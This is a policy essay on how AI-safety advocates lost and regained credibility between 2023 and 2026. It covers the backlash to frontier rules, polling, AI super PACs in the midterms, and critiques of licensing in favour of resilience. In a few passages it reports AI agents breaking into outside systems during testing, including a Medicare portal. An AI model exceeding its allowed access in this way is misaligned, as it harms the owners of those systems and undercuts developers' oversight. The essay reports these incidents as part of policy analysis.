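If the fights over Biden's order and SB 1047 made it harder to protect even a small testing body, then advocates of frontier rules lost credibility as well as the rules that failed, and officials and voters would be less willing to listen the next time. The worked example of acting early or waiting left out this loss of credibility, which could be the most serious loss. The advocates certainly faced a backlash in 2024 and 2025. People disagree about how much of it the advocates caused, and how much of it remained by the end of 2026 is worth checking.

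### How advocacy can use up credibility

In December 2024 Leicht gave a fairly complete account of how this happens. It starts with the problem the biological warnings illustrated, which Leicht compared to the boy who cried wolf. If advocates vividly describe a danger and it does not appear soon, officials may disbelieve later, better-founded warnings.

An official's trust in an advocate after a quiet year depends heavily on how the official remembers the warning. Suppose an advocate warns of a danger "within three years", and the official initially thinks there is a 50% chance the advocate is right. Suppose also that a real danger would be equally likely to appear in any month of the three years. If the danger hasn't appeared after one year, the official should still think the advocate has a 40% chance of being right, since 0.5 × 2/3 ÷ (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5) = 0.4. But if the official remembers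 only that disaster was close, and thinks a real danger would have had a 90% chance of appearing within the year, the same calculation gives 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%.

Even an official who remembers the warning correctly loses confidence in it as time passes. After 33 months without the danger appearing, the time between the July 2023 white paper and Mythos Preview, that confidence falls from 40% to about 8%. A correct forecast can therefore lose most of its credibility by the time it comes true, and some of what Leicht observed in 2024 would have happened however carefully advocates had spoken.

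The costs of regulation also come before its benefits. A company notices a reporting duty the day it starts, while the benefit is a disaster avoided years later. Leicht called this a recipe for unpopular policies. In the American cases, opposition formed even sooner, when hardly anyone had paid any costs. Biden's order required reports from a handful of companies, and SB 1047 never took effect.

In Europe, advocates who cared mainly about the rules for general-purpose models ended up defending the whole AI Act, alongside groups that conservatives and industry disliked. Leicht expected the label "decel", for someone who wants to slow technology down, to stick to them. Advocates also drew the opposite criticism from civil society groups, which suspected regulatory capture (an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it) because leading developers liked some of the testing requirements.

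Finally, opponents organise and stay organised. Leicht noted that critics of SB 1047 mostly kept opposing it after legislators made large concessions. He expected them to do better next time, because they already knew each other and knew which arguments worked. He doubted that all the effort since 2022 had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely.

### From a story about fellowships to the Paris summit

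Press scrutiny began with the funders. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics in the article said that this network steered Congress towards speculative dangers and that its preferred rules would help the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the funder. Those ties were real. For example, Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser had disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board. Many foundations and companies pay for fellows in Washington, but the story gave opponents a simple explanation for why so many people had started proposing similar rules at once.

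The accusation of regulatory capture was persuasive largely because Altman had called for licensing in his May 2023 testimony. The researchers had not written that testimony, and they had warned in their white paper that licensing could concentrate power. But after the best-known AI company had asked for licensing, anyone else who mentioned it sounded as if they were helping that company.

In July 2024 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced their support for Donald Trump. They objected to Biden's policy on AI, but also to his treatment of cryptocurrency and his proposal to tax investment gains before investors sold their assets. Republicans promised in their platform that month to repeal Biden's AI order, so the two parties now disagreed about its requirement that a few companies file reports.

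The low point came in February 2025 at the Paris summit, which followed those at Bletchley and Seoul. The organisers had already dropped "safety" from its name. Vice President JD Vance told the other governments that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He also took up the argument about regulatory capture that had started among critics of licensing, saying that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules serve the public or the incumbent. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

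### Leicht's diagnosis after Paris

Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published the same month, that the methods of 2023 had worked for reasons that no longer held. In 2023 politicians knew they understood little about AI, so experts could explain it to them and add their own cautions. Leicht credits repeated meetings of this kind with persuading Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, to found AISI and hold the Bletchley summit. By 2025 politicians thought they understood the subject. Experts had also acquired reputations, since anybody could look up which side they had taken on SB 1047.

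Advocates therefore needed political leverage, and Leicht looked for it in three places. Voters said they supported safety rules but did not rank them among the issues they cared about. Neither party had adopted the cause, which he described as "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" but not important enough for Democrats to enact. The remaining option was a quiet deal between the parties. Such deals tend to work only when a policy carries little political risk and neither side gains by attacking it, and safety rules had become politically risky.

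He blamed part of this on the safety movement's early choice to persuade elites, which left it with little to say to the public. The movement grew out of effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

Leicht warned against renaming safety "security" while keeping the same agenda, because officials would recognise the same people asking for the same things. Leicht also warned against accepting victories that would bring new enemies, for instance by joining another fight like the one over California's SB 1047 or allying with environmentalists against data centres.

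In the December essay, Leicht conceded that advocates had not acted too early if they believed 2023 was their only chance. In that case, he wrote, they should "if anything" have pushed harder, because what they won was neither binding nor lasting enough. So whether they acted too early depends on whether there would be a second chance.

His two essays support different conclusions on that point. In December he thought that many paths to dangerous AI would cause medium-sized harms along the way, which would alert the public without any help from advocates. In February he wrote that AI might go well until it went very badly, and that waiting for a wake-up call was not a compelling strategy. The February argument weakens the case for having waited, but events since then fit the December one better. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's agents alarmed governments without a catastrophe, and a second chance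 came in 2026.

Some of Leicht's other expectations were less accurate. Wiener returned to the California legislature in 2025 and won a milder law, with no obvious damage to the cause. Britain renamed its institute after "security", kept most of its work on severe risks, and gave it more money. In Washington, however, CAISI changed its agenda as well as its name, as Leicht had said would be necessary.

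### The opposite complaint

Other people who wanted strong rules thought advocates had done too little. A series of forum posts on AI governance, one of them titled *Shift resources to advocacy now*, argued that the field had put its money and people into research when it needed to persuade Congress and the public. On this view, the backlash did so much damage because it met no opposition. Members of Congress heard from companies that disliked the proposals and rarely from voters who wanted them.

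This reply agrees with Leicht more than it first appears to. Both sides think the movement lacked public support and that expert briefings could not replace it. Leicht thinks pushing for binding rules without that support made things worse. The reply is that advocates should have built the support and pushed anyway.

The reply is strongest on reporting duties, which were ready in 2023 and easy for voters to understand. It is weaker on licensing, because Muehlhauser had warned that none of his twelve ideas was ready for immediate use, and a larger campaign would not have changed that. If such a campaign had succeeded, the country might have had strict licences in 2024 for models that could barely hack, and the complaint about crying wolf would have been much easier to make.

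It also makes a prediction, which is that advocates with real money and a public campaign would do better. They had both by 2026.

### Broad support, low priority

Most Americans say they want rules for AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 86% favoured requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were against. Asked about the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from earlier in September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

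The 86% is more impressive than most such numbers because the question includes a downside, though not the one opponents raise most often, losing ground to China. People also find it easy to support unspecified standards.

Fear of AI was common well before the events of 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The survey came eight months after Vance's speech, when the federal government showed little interest in the subject. If two years of warnings had taught the public to ignore them, the number should have been much lower. Even if advocates had lost credibility in Washington, the poll shows little sign that they had lost it with the public.

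The parties' quarrel seems not to have reached most voters either. In July 2026 Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Some of them may not have known what the parties' policies were, but fewer would have agreed with neither party if voters firmly saw AI as a Democratic issue.

Leicht was right about priority, though. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey, asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to people deciding how to vote in November. Inflation and the cost of living got 93%, and AI and data centres together got 6%, with hardly any difference between the parties. Staffers can be wrong about voters, but their guess affects how members of Congress spend their time.

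They don't seem to have been far wrong. In late October, Saad (2026) reported for Gallup in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

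### The resignation of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reported that the post had 104 million views by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. Newspapers and broadcasters in several countries covered the resignation and Hubinger's estimate.

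The effect on opinion is harder to see than the effect on attention. The 63% reported the following week in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) is not directly comparable with the 53% from the year before, because the polls used different questions. YouGov had asked how likely the destruction of humanity was, while the September figure, judging by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), seems to include people who saw only a moderate risk. The September figure could therefore easily include people who think extinction unlikely, whom YouGov's figure would leave out.

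The Quinnipiac University Poll offers a better comparison because it repeated a question from March. In late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected the opposite. These figures had changed little since March, before Mythos Preview, the rogue agents and the resignation. The question is about daily life and could miss a change in how people think about extinction. Even so, the simplest reading is that most people already distrusted AI, and that Coxon's post gave them and their politicians an occasion to talk about it.

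Politicians talked about Coxon's resignation. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime, Common Dreams reported. President Trump signed the accord with six AI companies three weeks after the resignation. Australia's Medicare breach and other incidents became public in the same weeks, so nobody can say how much Coxon contributed to these responses.

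His warning was also more alarming than almost anything in the 2023 proposals, which had mostly put loss of control last. In 2025, advocates had reason to think that talk of extinction would make officials stop listening. In September 2026 it got officials' attention, probably because it came from people inside the companies and because officials could now connect it with incidents.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

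The organised opposition that Leicht had predicted arrived in August 2025 as Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with about $100 million. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and one national standard. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the aim more bluntly, as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

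The cryptocurrency industry had invented the method. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 punishing a few of the industry's opponents and supporting its allies in both parties. A group like this doesn't have to win every race, because if the first legislator it attacks loses badly enough, others may avoid the subject.

A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to support stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of it went to elections. For the first time, people who wanted frontier rules could match their opponents' spending. But their most prominent backer was now a company the rules would cover, which strengthened the 2023 allegations of regulatory capture.

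The two networks opposed each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of Sataua's figures. All outside groups combined spent over $40 million, more than in any other House primary of the cycle.

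Leading the Future beat Bores, the legislator it most wanted to defeat, and a future sponsor of a frontier bill might reasonably remember that. But he finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The result is therefore poor evidence that the district's voters rejected AI safety.

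Bores's defeat isn't good evidence for the power of money either, since his supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. That is awkward for people who think a lack of advocacy was the main problem. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Bores as saying afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A losing candidate has reason to emphasize the positive, but the other side seems to have drawn a similar conclusion.

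The campaign does not seem to have frightened state legislators, at least in Illinois. The state's senators passed SB 315 almost unanimously while the attack on Bores was under way, and the governor signed the bill after Bores had lost.

### The November elections

After the primaries, Leading the Future became cautious. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Sledge calculated that 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the campaign-finance watchdog Public Citizen told him the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI that might take their jobs. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

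AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. They had mixed results in four of the closer races in November, and their wins and losses did not correspond to anyone's views on AI.

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R), $4.8 million, including money from a pro-data-centre PAC | | Annie Andrews (D) |
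| Nebraska, Senate | | Pete Ricketts (R), about $270,000 | Ricketts |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D), about $260,000 | Scott Singer (R), about $860,000 | Moskowitz |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R), about $590,000 | | Sam Forstag (D) |

Public First overstated the result when it called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed lost, and in Florida the network that wanted light rules had backed the Democrat who won. Democrats had a very good year generally, and Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, notes that the country voted more than four points further towards them than public polling had suggested. Republican candidates would lose in a swing of that size whatever they or their donors thought about AI.

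Super PACs' win rates are even less useful. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in about 92% of its races, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, so a high win rate would be weak evidence of its influence. The day after the election, White counted that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of twelve competitive races (*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*), but that tally combines the two industries, and crypto supplied most of the money.

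The one clear message voters sent about AI was that they opposed data centres. They rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and Andrews won in South Carolina after calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". In May, Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, had already reported that seven in ten Americans opposed having one nearby, with 48% of all Americans strongly opposed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reported big majorities against them in exit polls. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits this anger with helping Democrats in key races.

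People also worried about their jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who feared technology would make their job obsolete rose by seven points in a year, to 27%. None of this amounts to a mandate for safety frameworks or incident reports, because a politician can oppose a data centre without having a view on what the models inside it should be allowed to do.

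Leicht had warned safety advocates against joining an alliance against data centres because it would tie them to an unpopular cause, but the cause turned out to be very popular. He may still be right that joining would have made them look like opponents of technology in general and alienated some of the officials they were trying to persuade.

### What would have happened anyway

Much of the backlash would probably have happened without the pivot. Trump won in 2024 on issues such as prices and immigration, and on his first day he cancelled dozens of Biden's executive orders. A Biden order on AI would have been at risk even if it had not covered frontier models.

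Rivalry with China was another cause. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at low cost, and American technology shares fell sharply. Vance spoke in Paris two weeks later. Any administration would have found it harder then to ask American developers to slow down, regardless of what researchers had written in 2023.

The industry's money is the hardest cause to separate from the pivot. Crypto companies had already shown that a super PAC could frighten Congress, and AI companies had much to lose from state laws, most of which had nothing to do with frontier models. Leading the Future would very likely exist without the white paper or SB 1047. But it spent more against the co-author of a frontier law than on any other congressional candidate in the contests described here, so the pivot's proposals seem to have affected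 where some of the money went, if not the total.

That leaves a smaller set of effects that the pivot plausibly caused. The talk of licences made accusations of regulatory capture believable. The opponents got to know each other during the fight over SB 1047, which also made some experts look partisan. Leicht's account of these effects seems right, but none of the polls or votes measures them directly.

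### How long the damage lasted, and among whom

There is no sign that advocates lost credibility with the public. Most Americans already feared AI in the middle of the period, and at the end most still feared it and wanted rules. But advocates never had much of the public's attention to lose, and public support for rules still doesn't decide many votes.

State legislators became less willing to support frontier AI regulation in 2024, when support for SB 1047 narrowed as the bill advanced. That willingness seems to have returned by 2026, when both parties in Illinois voted for SB 315. Alarm about Mythos Preview may explain part of that vote, but a lasting loss of trust should still have been visible in it.

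The loss of credibility among federal Republicans was real but mostly temporary. About sixteen months after Vance's speech, the same administration asked developers for early access to their models. Republicans have not regained any willingness to compel developers by a general rule, but that may have less to do with the old warnings than with the party's usual dislike of regulation.

The loss of credibility looks most lasting among the venture capitalists and the parts of the industry that funded Leading the Future. They disliked the proposals in 2023 and still do, and Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million in the bank. Calling this a loss is slightly misleading, though, because advocates may never have had any credibility with these funders.

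Even a temporary loss of credibility can do harm if it comes at the wrong time. The administration was least willing to listen between January 2025 and April 2026, the last period when Congress could have written a federal reporting law before a model with dangerous hacking ability existed. The election and the race with China explain most of that unwillingness. But the fights of 2023 and 2024 may also have driven away a few allies who might have kept a narrow bill alive in those months.

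## What the focus on frontier models left out

The pivot could also have done harm even if every proposal had become law and worked as planned. If researchers, funders and officials settled in 2023 on rules for the most capable models, they may have stopped working on other problems that mattered as much.

### How early answers narrow a field

Funders who want better compute thresholds pay for work on them, and young researchers learn the subject because it offers jobs. Official consultations can also influence what people work on. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Commerce Department agency received 1,447 comments when it asked the public in 2023 about audits and other ways to hold AI developers to account. Even people who thought audits were a side issue had good reason to write about them, because the agency had asked.

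Early definitions also carry over into later bills. The 10^26 FLOP threshold appeared in the white paper, then in Biden's order, SB 1047 and three state laws. The lists of catastrophic harms spread in much the same way. A legislator who copies one of these texts gets a working definition of a frontier developer, but no clause on lost jobs or on a company's power over its customers.

### The reply in the white paper

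Critics pointed to different omissions, some of them before the pivot. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argued that the dominant vision of AI, large autonomous systems that outperform people, tends to concentrate power and decisions in an engineering elite. Divya Siddarth later contributed to the July 2023 white paper, so at least one of its writers had criticized concentrated power. After their workshops, Toner and Fist warned that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not mainly come from the most advanced systems, so policymakers who looked only at the frontier would neglect them.

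Anderljung and colleagues agreed in their white paper, calling frontier regulation "one part of a broader policy portfolio" and saying that governments should deal urgently with the risks of existing systems. They also mentioned nearly every subject that critics later said the field had ignored.

| Subject | What the white paper said about it |
|---|---|
| Harms from systems already in use | Urgent, but a matter for other policies |
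| Power of a few companies | A possible side effect of licensing; governments should prevent abuses of market dominance and support wide access to low-risk systems |
| Abuse of power by a government | A real danger; which checks and balances would reduce it? |
| Open models | Developers should hold back dangerous ones until they can release them safely |
| Society's ability to defend itself | An open question, and more important if millions of people can build such models |
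| International agreement | Allies could build a common regime over time |
| Sharing the gains | A footnote: leading countries could subsidise AI in poorer ones in return for help against proliferation |

This is a good defence of the white paper, since no paper can cover everything, but a weaker one of the field, because somebody has to write the rest of the portfolio. The white paper gave developers four fairly specific safety standards, while most of the subjects in the table got a paragraph or less.

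### Howard on concentrated power

In the essay published within days of the white paper, Howard considers two possible futures. If AI stops improving well before it can threaten society, strict rules for models are unnecessary, and the worst result is some regulatory capture. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is the future the rules were written for, Howard argues that they would do more damage, because a few companies would have the full models while everyone else would get a narrow service such as a chatbot. People inside those companies could retrain a model, study how it works and use it to build a better one, so their lead would grow. They would also know more than the government regulating them. A licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, and ambitious people would try to join it.

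Some of this has happened, though not because of licensing. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, launch partners such as Apple and JPMorganChase got a model that most of their smaller competitors could not use. OpenAI later restricted some of its models in a similar way. No law required Anthropic to choose its partners, so Howard's division between insiders and outsiders can arise without any frontier rules. The division has been temporary so far, at least in hacking, where open models have caught up within months.

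Howard preferred to let everyone use the most powerful models, trusting that most people would use them to create and protect. Releasing Mythos Preview this way would have given attackers and defenders the same ability to find software flaws on the same day. Defenders would have been at a disadvantage, because after finding a flaw they have to write a fix and get millions of people to install it. Giving defenders a head start of a few months seems well worth some inequality in access.

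Howard's smaller proposals look better now. One was to use AI to find the sensitive infrastructure that needs protecting, which is roughly what Project Glasswing did for software. Another was to require disclosure, and sometimes a safety check, when somebody connects an AI system to such infrastructure. But Howard also wrote "We have time", citing an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1%, and the progress of the next three years made that estimate a poor reason to wait.

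### The case against licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more practical argument a month before the white paper, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, so governments would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. Such monitoring works only while training is expensive. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold. They estimated that training Falcon, then one of the best open language models, would cost less than $1 million, using 384 chips for two months. They thought licensing would delay the spread of a capability by a few years at most.

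Narayanan and Kapoor also expected licensing to make some risks worse by leaving most people dependent on a few models. Thousands of apps built on one model share its security flaws. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same person. The few developers would also gain influence over public opinion and what people are allowed to say. Later that month they called for companies to publish transparency reports, a proposal much closer than licensing to what American states eventually enacted.

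The two halves of the argument are in tension, since a law that nobody can enforce should not keep many competitors out. Both can be true if licensing mostly stops people who obey the law. The estimated delay also weakens the case for licensing less than it seems to. In 2026 defenders had only months before open models caught up with closed ones, so "a few years" would have given them far more time.

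Guha and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, examined licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing. Stanford HAI had published a short version of their argument in November 2023, while the first rules were taking shape. They describe two ways regulation can fail to serve its purpose.

The first is regulatory mismatch, in which a rule does little about the harm that prompted it. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, for example, would have required licences only from platforms with very large sales and user numbers. OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT, so the bill would have missed the sort of company people were worried about.

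Guha and colleagues use biological weapons as their main example. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and got the names of four possible pandemic pathogens and advice on obtaining them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar information on Wikipedia. They concluded that officials might do more good by checking the laboratories and suppliers that an attacker would need, some of which did not belong to the industry's consortium for screening orders. The later trial by Active Site, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage at laboratory work, supports that conclusion. But Anthropic's planning trial, in which people with its model scored far higher than people with only the internet, suggests that the comparison with Wikipedia is out of date.

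The second failure is value conflict, in which one goal of regulation gets in the way of another. To check whether a programme treats racial groups equally, an agency needs to know people's race, but privacy law requires it to collect as little personal data as possible. When the US government ordered agencies to look for such disparities, 21 of 25 reported problems with data. Open models create a similar conflict because they are easier for outsiders to examine for bias but also easier for criminals to use. Proposals to achieve safety, fairness and openness together obscure the need to choose between them when they conflict.

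Licensing has further problems. A regulator can design a crash test because it knows how people use cars, but a general-purpose model has no particular task. The Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, but each has a fairly narrow purpose. Developers also update models often, and it is unclear whether each update would need a new licence. Carpenter and Ezell add that nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms from frontier AI are. That makes it hard to decide what a pre-approval experiment should measure.

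Slow review may be the worst problem. In 2018, the FDA took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard new drug. At that pace, a regulator could still have been reviewing a model when equally capable open models were available. An AI agency might work faster, but Guha and colleagues doubt that government could hire enough experts.

They advise policymakers to ask first whether a harm is specific to AI or exposes a gap in other law. This is a useful question, and the answer does not always support the critics. For biological weapons, the gap largely concerns laboratories, and for many cyberattacks it concerns unpatched software. But when OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during testing, the fault lay in how the developer trained and supervised its models. Computer-crime law might punish such a break-in, but rules for developers are the more natural way to prevent it.

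### A government with power over developers

The white paper warned that "narrow political interests" might abuse a government's power to restrict models. In 2026 the Trump administration used such power several times. In June an export-control letter led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. In July the administration was reportedly deciding which companies could use new models, and in September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers.

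It is hard to say whether any of this was abuse. In June officials could point to a reported weakness in Anthropic's safeguards, but they explained little in their letter. When officials explain so little, neither the company nor the public can easily tell a security decision from a political one.

Opponents can fairly say that licensing would give every future administration this power. A president who disliked a developer could delay its models for months without stating a political reason. But the administration restricted Anthropic without a licensing law, and a good statute would at least have made officials give reasons and let the company appeal.

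American law already sets some limits on AI regulation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may protect models to some degree without ruling out regulation, and that due process is harder to satisfy. A government that licenses models must say clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in one, because officials cannot take away that interest without fair procedure. If the law is vague about this, a developer may lose access to its market before it knows what it can challenge in court.

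Limits on the regulator were therefore a serious omission. The white paper raised the question of which checks and balances a government would need but did not answer it. Researchers worked far more on which models a rule should cover than on what should happen when an official applies it unfairly.

### Resilience as an alternative

Another approach, usually called resilience, is to assume that dangerous abilities will spread and try to make society better at withstanding them. It includes fixing software, guarding laboratories and making sure that hospitals can keep working after an attack.

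*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announces a research organisation called STABL, is the best current statement of a wider agenda. It sorts people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a capable model and its effects in the world. Many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who look mainly to slower progress to keep people safe. Others take only the obstacles seriously and try to protect existing jobs and institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously.

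Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. An enthusiast may ignore the trials, and a sceptic may stop the discussion there. Kapoor and colleagues would go on to ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less reliable.

They plan to measure particular benefits and harms of AI, study its effects on work, and propose reforms to institutions. They also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want it to become central, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. This develops a view that Narayanan and Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. The new agenda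 also goes beyond their opposition to licensing. Its first item is how to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, which many supporters of frontier rules also want to know.

The attacks of autumn 2026 are good evidence for emphasising resilience, since the attackers used old flaws and cheap tools. Governments could have started much of the necessary work in 2023. Biden's order included some of it, but the public argument was mostly about licences and thresholds.

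By late 2026 it was becoming harder to argue that resilience work was neglected by funders. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI" and that British searches for "AI resilience" had risen 4,500% in a year. Committing money does not by itself make hospitals safer, and a term this popular can soon be applied to almost anything. If a foundation tied to a leading developer pays for much of the work, resilience research will face the same questions about independence that frontier research faced in 2023.

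Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A water company that depends on an ordinary, non-frontier model could fail badly, and no compute threshold would alert a regulator to the risk.

Resilience has limits too. Better security might have kept OpenAI's agents out of the Medicare portal, but it would not have changed the training that led them to break in. Defending every possible victim is also a slow way to deal with a fault in one company's models. The STABL agenda barely covers agreements between countries, so even this broader programme leaves out part of Dafoe's original field.

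### Was attention taken from other work?

The bills that states considered don't suggest that frontier models crowded out everything else. Most of the state bills that the Future of Privacy Forum counted in 2025 had nothing to do with frontier models, and only three states had enacted frontier laws by July 2026. New York City began enforcing its law on bias audits for hiring software in July 2023, the same month the white paper appeared. The best test would compare the subjects of papers, grants and job advertisements before and after 2023, but without such a count, state bills are the most useful evidence.

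The number of bills is a rough measure of attention, because one prominent bill can take up more of a legislature's time than twenty minor ones, and many are introduced only to please voters. Still, the pivot does not seem to have drawn state legislators' attention away from discrimination, work and privacy. Biden's executive order covered all three as well as frontier models. In Europe, the rules for high-risk uses did fall behind those for models, but the stated reason was that technical standards were not ready.

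Kagan-Kans (2026) offers another explanation for some of the neglect, arguing in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left largely refused to engage seriously with the technology and preferred to mock or ignore it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, quoted in the article, says the left "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. Achiam works for a company that the left often criticises, and unions and civil rights groups did fight over AI bills. But if few people on the left were working on how to share the wealth from very advanced AI, there was little such work for frontier researchers to displace.

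Much of the attention to frontier models was probably new. After ChatGPT's release, politicians who had never thought about AI took an interest, and within five months Britain had created a £100 million taskforce. There is no sign that this money would otherwise have paid for research on biased hiring software. The clearest case of displacement occurred within a single institution in 2025, when British ministers removed bias from AISI's remit and gave it a team on criminal misuse. This was a new government's political choice, which researchers had not asked for in their 2023 proposals.

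The focus on frontier models more plausibly displaced other work within the small field that made the pivot. Officials wanted advice on thresholds and testing from the same people who knew most about long-run governance, and an expert who spends a year on a definition has less time to study relations between states. Dafoe had warned that detailed blueprints for international control would fail, so some of the lost work may have had little value. But he had also wanted experts to be ready when they were needed. By late 2026 European officials were seeking an international agreement on AI, but work on who should share in AI's gains had advanced little beyond the white paper's footnote.
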